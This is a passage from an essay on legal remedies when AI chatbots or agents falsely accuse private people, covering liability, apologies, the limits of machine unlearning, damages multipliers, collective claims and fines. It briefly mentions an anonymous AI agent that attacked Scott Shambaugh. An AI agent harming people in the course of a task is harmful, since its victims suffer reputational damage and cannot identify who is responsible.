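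Some of the people who could most easily prevent harm are impossible to identify. When Keller-Sutter filed her complaint, she knew only the X user's screen name, and Shambaugh still does not know who ran the agent. A German court can make a platform reveal what it knows about someone who posted a criminal insult, but that may be only a throwaway e-mail address. If the platform or the developer had to pay instead, victims would have someone to sue, but the defendant would be paying for a stranger's deliberate act. A more modest rule would require companies that host agents to record who runs each one, and hold them liable only if they cannot name that person.

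A deployer with no money has little reason to take care, because it can lose no more than it owns. Joint liability moves the risk that the deployer can't pay from the victim to the developer, which may then refuse to supply small firms or charge them more. Compulsory insurance is the usual solution for cars, and the European Parliament's 2020 proposal would have required it for operators of high-risk AI systems. But insurers would have trouble pricing harm to reputation while awards remain so unpredictable.

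The argument could also shift some of the loss to the victim. The teacher could ask a few popular chatbots about herself every month and report any false answers. That might take her ten minutes, which would be cheaper per accusation than any filter. A court that looked only at the cost of prevention could conclude that she should have done so and reduce her award. Most people would find that unfair, since she did nothing to create the risk and gains nothing from the chatbot. The cheapest-preventer test is therefore better suited to dividing damages among defendants than to deciding whether she should receive them.

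## What the awards repair and whether they deter

Whichever company pays the teacher, the parents who asked the chatbot about her have still read that she assaulted a pupil. An award can't change their view of her unless they hear about it, and a few thousand euros may not change how a company with millions of users behaves. Courts can order remedies other than payment, and lawmakers have other ways to make carelessness expensive.

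### What a sum of money tells people

Lord Hailsham, an English judge, explained in a 1972 libel case how money can help restore a lost reputation. If the lie resurfaces years later, the claimant "must be able to point to a sum" large enough to convince a bystander that the charge was baseless. The European Court of Human Rights quotes the passage in its *Tolstoy* judgment, which is free to read on BAILII.

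On this view an award is a public signal, so its size matters. A school governor who learns that the teacher won €8,000 will probably believe her. If the teacher won €300 under data protection law, the governor may conclude that the lie was minor. A confidential settlement, however large, cannot serve as a public signal. Money can also console the victim and pay for therapy or a move to another town.

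### Apologies and published judgments

Under Article 723 of the Japanese Civil Code, a court can order a defamer to take suitable measures to restore the victim's honour, instead of or in addition to damages. According to Monolith Law Office's *Introducing Examples of Apology Advertisements as Measures to Restore Reputation*, people often consider money alone insufficient because defamation lowers a person's standing in society. The typical measure is an apology advertisement in a newspaper. Japanese lawyers call damages for non-economic loss *isharyo*, which Rodriguez Samudio, who writes on Japanese tort law, translates as "apology money".

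Japan's Supreme Court held in 1970 that Article 723 protects a person's standing among others, not their self-esteem, so it would not help someone if nobody else had seen the chatbot's answer. Forced apologies also raise a constitutional problem because they may violate freedom of conscience. Japan's Supreme Court upheld them in 1956 where the text only states the truth and expresses regret, but South Korea's Constitutional Court struck them down in 1991 and Taiwan's did so in 2022. The objection is weaker when the defendant is a company whose software made something up.

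Article 1000 of China's Civil Code requires an apology or other measure to match the manner of the violation and the extent of its effects. If the defendant refuses, the court can publish an announcement or the judgment at the defendant's expense. A forced apology may do little to repair a reputation. Only the Nanjing lawyer received Baidu's letter, for example, and a plain statement that the accusation was false would have been more useful for him to show clients.

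Spain's 1982 statute on honour allows a court to order publication of the judgment with at least the same reach as the original intrusion. In the teacher's case, that should mean reaching the same people. If a local newspaper with 20,000 readers printed the judgment, almost all of them would learn of the accusation for the first time. A message to the 40 accounts that received the false answer would do more good.

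The wording of a correction matters. In experiments published in 1994, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people reports about a warehouse fire and then withdrew one detail. Many people still used that detail to explain the fire, but fewer did when the correction offered another cause. "This answer was wrong" may therefore work less well than "our system made this up, and no source reports any conviction".

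### Why a model is harder to correct than a newspaper

A newspaper can change the false sentence in its online article and print a correction. A chatbot company can do the equivalent only if the falsehood came from a web page that the system retrieved, because there is no stored sentence to change when the model generated the accusation itself.

Machine unlearning refers to attempts to make a trained model forget something. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) separate two aims that people often confuse: removing the influence of particular training data on the model's parameters, and suppressing certain content in its output. The only sure way to remove the data is to train a new model without it, which is usually too expensive. Even then, the new model can produce similar content by generalising from the rest of its training data.

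Removal does not fit the teacher's case, because no document about her conviction exists. Bellemans, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Tool for the Job*, point out that invented personal data leave no record that anyone could access, correct or erase. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the GDPR, whose right to correction assumes that someone can locate the error. Deleting the two or three true mentions of the teacher from the training data might make things worse, since the model would have less information about her and would have to guess more.

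If the model had instead learned the accusation from a malicious blog post, there would at least be something specific to unlearn, but recent tests of unlearning are discouraging. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied six methods to three language models and asked indirectly about the deleted facts. A model that no longer tells users Tom Cruise's nationality, for instance, may still name the continent his country is on. One method cut correct answers by 64 per cent for one kind of indirect question but by only 28 per cent for another. On the smallest model, the method that removed the facts most thoroughly cut correct answers by 93 per cent but also halved the model's score on a reasoning test. Another method preserved almost all of the model's reasoning ability but removed the facts poorly.

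Facts that a model has been made to forget can also return. Qian and colleagues stored the smallest model's parameters at lower precision, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, and recovered more than 80 per cent of the facts that two of the methods had suppressed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that later training on harmless material can also bring facts back. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks could therefore restore the accusation without noticing.

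These experiments used general knowledge and the Harry Potter books. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 deletion methods on personal details, mostly from the e-mails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. Most methods changed mainly the last layers of the model and left the information in the earlier ones. Even with their own improved method, Chen and colleagues could recover about 30 per cent of the details after further training. Deleting some people's details also weakened the model's memory of others, but who had written to whom did not predict who was affected.

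*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) deleted the profiles of invented authors from a model, then asked it unexpected free-form questions. Information leaked in 74 per cent of cases after ordinary deletion and in 62 per cent with the paper's own method. Other people's deletion requests can also cause leaks. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of Bob, who checks a model, finds nothing about himself and makes no deletion request. After the company processes everyone else's requests, the model starts to reveal his data.

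None of these studies tested a large commercial chatbot, and some of the recovery methods require access to the model's parameters, which a parent typing a question doesn't have. The studies still show that a company's promise that it has deleted a fact is not enough. The teacher should ask for evidence, such as the chatbot's answers to varied questions about her, collected again after each update.

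Companies tend to suppress false outputs. In noyb's 2024 case, OpenAI said it could only block prompts. In the Holmen case, the false murder story disappeared after ChatGPT gained web search, but noyb maintains that the false information remains in the system (Dawn, 2025). OpenAI told the BBC that the complaint concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls it an open question whether a filter can satisfy the GDPR's duty of accuracy or whether the company has to fix the model.

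A filter that works protects the teacher's reputation as well as changing the model would, because readers see only the output. But a filter on her name may miss an answer about "the Year 4 teacher at the village school". It would also block true answers about her and anyone who shares her name. Having the model search reliable sources before answering is a better repair, but there may be none about a private person.

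### What the company expects to pay

If corrections are difficult and readers are hard to reach, it matters more that companies prevent false accusations. Damages give them a reason to do so, but a weaker one than the size of the awards suggests.

Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses 1,000 people like the teacher in a year, and each suffers harm *H* worth €8,000, the figure from the German illustration. The total harm is €8 million. A share *p* of the victims sue, and assume for now that each wins exactly *H*. The company expects to pay *pH* per victim. If *p* is 5 per cent, that comes to €400 per victim, or €400,000 in all.

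A share that small is plausible because the answers are private. If a quarter of the victims find out and a fifth of those sue, *p* is 0.25 × 0.2, or 5 per cent.

If better testing cost €1 million a year and prevented three in four of the accusations, it would prevent €6 million of harm but save the company only €300,000 in damages. A company that considered only damages would not pay for it.

Multiplying each award by 1/*p* would close the gap. With *p* at 5 per cent the multiplier is 20, so each of the 50 claimants would receive €160,000 and the company would pay the full €8 million. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) use this reasoning to argue that deterrence normally justifies damages above the harm caused only where the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability.

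| Share of victims who sue and win | Company pays without a multiplier | Multiplier needed | Award per claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | €8,000,000 | 1 | €8,000 |
| 50% | €4,000,000 | 2 | €16,000 |
| 20% | €1,600,000 | 5 | €40,000 |
| 5% | €400,000 | 20 | €160,000 |
| 1% | €80,000 | 100 | €800,000 |

If half of the 50 claimants lost, the multiplier would have to rise from 20 to 40. If each case cost the company another €4,000 in lawyers' fees, the multiplier would fall only slightly, from 20 to 19.5. A multiplier of about 3.4 would be enough to make the €1 million of testing worthwhile, but only a multiplier of 20 would give the company a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

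The formula requires a court to know how many victims never sued, which nobody can find out without searching the company's logs. The table shows how much a wrong guess matters.

Legal thresholds weaken deterrence further. Claims below the German gravity threshold receive no award, so a multiplier doesn't increase what the company pays. If courts count only the harm after a complaint, the company pays nothing for the 750 people who never find out and so can't complain. Companies then have a reason to answer complaints quickly but little reason to prevent the first false answer.

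Companies respond to things other than damages. OpenAI blocked the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue in 2023 but never did. However, his story made news around the world, and someone like a schoolteacher can't count on such coverage.

### Closing the gap without multiplying awards

European courts are unlikely to multiply awards by 20, because they dislike punishment in civil cases. The other proposals are meant to include more of the victims or to make the company pay someone else.

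The EU's Directive 2020/1828 requires member states to let approved organisations sue businesses on behalf of consumers for injunctions and compensation. It covers breaches of listed EU laws, including the GDPR, but not national defamation law. The teacher would therefore have to rely on her data protection claim, and the company might object that she is not its consumer. Member states can choose whether people must sign up to join such a claim or are included unless they opt out.

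Since 2020, Dutch law has gone further by allowing a foundation to claim damages for a whole group, which includes affected residents of the Netherlands unless they opt out. The court can sort members into categories and set a sum for each. If all 1,000 victims lived there and stayed in the claim, *p* would approach 100 per cent and no multiplier would be needed.

Harm to dignity is hard to claim collectively, though, because it varies from person to person. In 2023 an Amsterdam court refused to let foundations claim non-material damages collectively from TikTok for that reason. False accusations vary even more than tracking does, in both wording and audience. Investors who finance collective claims also take a share of the money, and a company may settle a weak claim because there are so many claimants. European experience with collective data protection claims is still short; noyb launched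 its first collective redress project in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025 out now!*.

A fixed tariff would make individual claims cheap. Airline passengers in the EU can already claim €250, €400 or €600 for a cancelled flight, depending mainly on distance, without proving a loss. Suppose a law set €3,000 for a false criminal accusation that somebody else has read, claimed by form, and 40 per cent of the 1,000 victims applied. The company would pay €1.2 million, three times as much as in the original example, and few victims would need a lawyer. But someone who lost a job would receive the same as someone whose only reader dismissed the accusation. A tariff in data protection cases could not replace full compensation under Article 82, so people with serious losses would still have to sue. It would also tempt people to coax a chatbot into falsely accusing them in front of a friend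 so that they could claim the money.

Compensation funds would help most where the defendant is bankrupt or unknown, as with the person behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. New Zealand has paid accident victims from a public scheme since 1974, regardless of fault, and in return mostly bars them from suing for damages. A levy of eight cents per user, across 100 million users, would cover the €8 million in the example. But if every company paid the same levy per user, a company that halved its errors would save nothing. Charging more to companies with more complaints would restore the incentive to reduce errors, but would also reward companies for making it hard to complain.

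Insurance also ensures that victims get paid, and an insurer can require testing before it offers cover. A fully insured company has less reason to be careful, so insurers usually leave part of each loss with the customer. Insurers may not want to cover harm from AI outputs at all. In January 2026 Verisk, an American firm that drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, one of which applies only to the part of a business policy that covers libel.

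Regulators' fines make up the shortfall in damages most directly, because the regulator can count every victim, including those who never learned of the harm. In the example, a fine of €7.6 million on top of the €400,000 in damages would make the company pay the full €8 million without giving any claimant a windfall. GDPR fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Irish regulator fined Google €403 million over its use of location data and gave it six months to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ireland’s data watchdog has fined Google €403M over location data*).

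Complaints to regulators are slow. noyb's website listed 890 cases in October 2026, and 408 of them, including Holmen's, were still pending. Fines also don't compensate the victim, but they would be a good supplement to the teacher's own claim, provided that regulators impose them.

### How large awards restrict speech

The strongest legal limit on very large awards comes from a case about a historical pamphlet. Nikolai Tolstoy had accused Lord Aldington, a former British officer, of being responsible for handing Cossacks and Yugoslavs over to communist forces in 1945. In 1989 an English jury awarded Aldington £1.5 million, three times the previous record for libel. The judge had told the jury to compensate Aldington and not to punish Tolstoy. Aldington offered to accept £300,000, but Tolstoy refused and had still paid nothing when the case reached the European Court of Human Rights.

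In July 1995 the European Court of Human Rights held that the award violated Tolstoy's freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges wrote that damages for defamation must bear "a reasonable relationship of proportionality to the injury to ...". They objected to the size of the award combined with the lack of effective control over it, because at the time the English Court of Appeal could overturn a jury's figure only if it was irrational. They accepted that the law need not let a defendant predict the sum, and they found that the injunction did not violate Article 10, since it only stopped Tolstoy from repeating the libel.

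By then, the English Court of Appeal had used a new power to cut the broadcaster Esther Rantzen's damages against a newspaper from £250,000 to £110,000, asking whether a reasonable jury could have thought the larger sum necessary. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights accepted an Irish award of £300,000 to a politician because the Irish courts had reviewed it properly. It found against Russia in *Tolmachev v. Russia* because Russian courts had awarded two judges a very large sum against a local journalist without checking that it was proportionate. Human Rights Action's *Bulletin XIV*, a guide to this case law, adds that courts must consider the wider "chilling effect" of an award on the media.

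This test is a serious obstacle to the multiplier. An award of €160,000 to the teacher would deliberately be set at 20 times her injury, and it would be well above what Caroline of Monaco received. The other sums under discussion, from a few hundred to some tens of thousands of euros, are far below the Tolstoy award.

Economists would also worry about losing useful services. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chatbot gives a million answers a year about private people, each worth €20 to the person asking, and that the company earns €2 from each. The answers are worth €20 million to users and do €8 million of harm. With the full multiplier, the company could spend €1 million on testing and still owe €2 million in damages, a total of €3 million against €2 million of revenue. It would stop answering such questions, including a tenant's question about whether a landlord has lost cases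 over withheld deposits.

That argument is incomplete because the people who benefit from the €20 million, such as the tenant who gets a useful answer, are not the people who are harmed, such as the teacher who is accused. It also assumes that the company must answer everything or nothing, although the company could refuse only to report crimes without a source. A newspaper's earnings also differ from what its readers gain, and courts still make it pay for the damage its false stories do.
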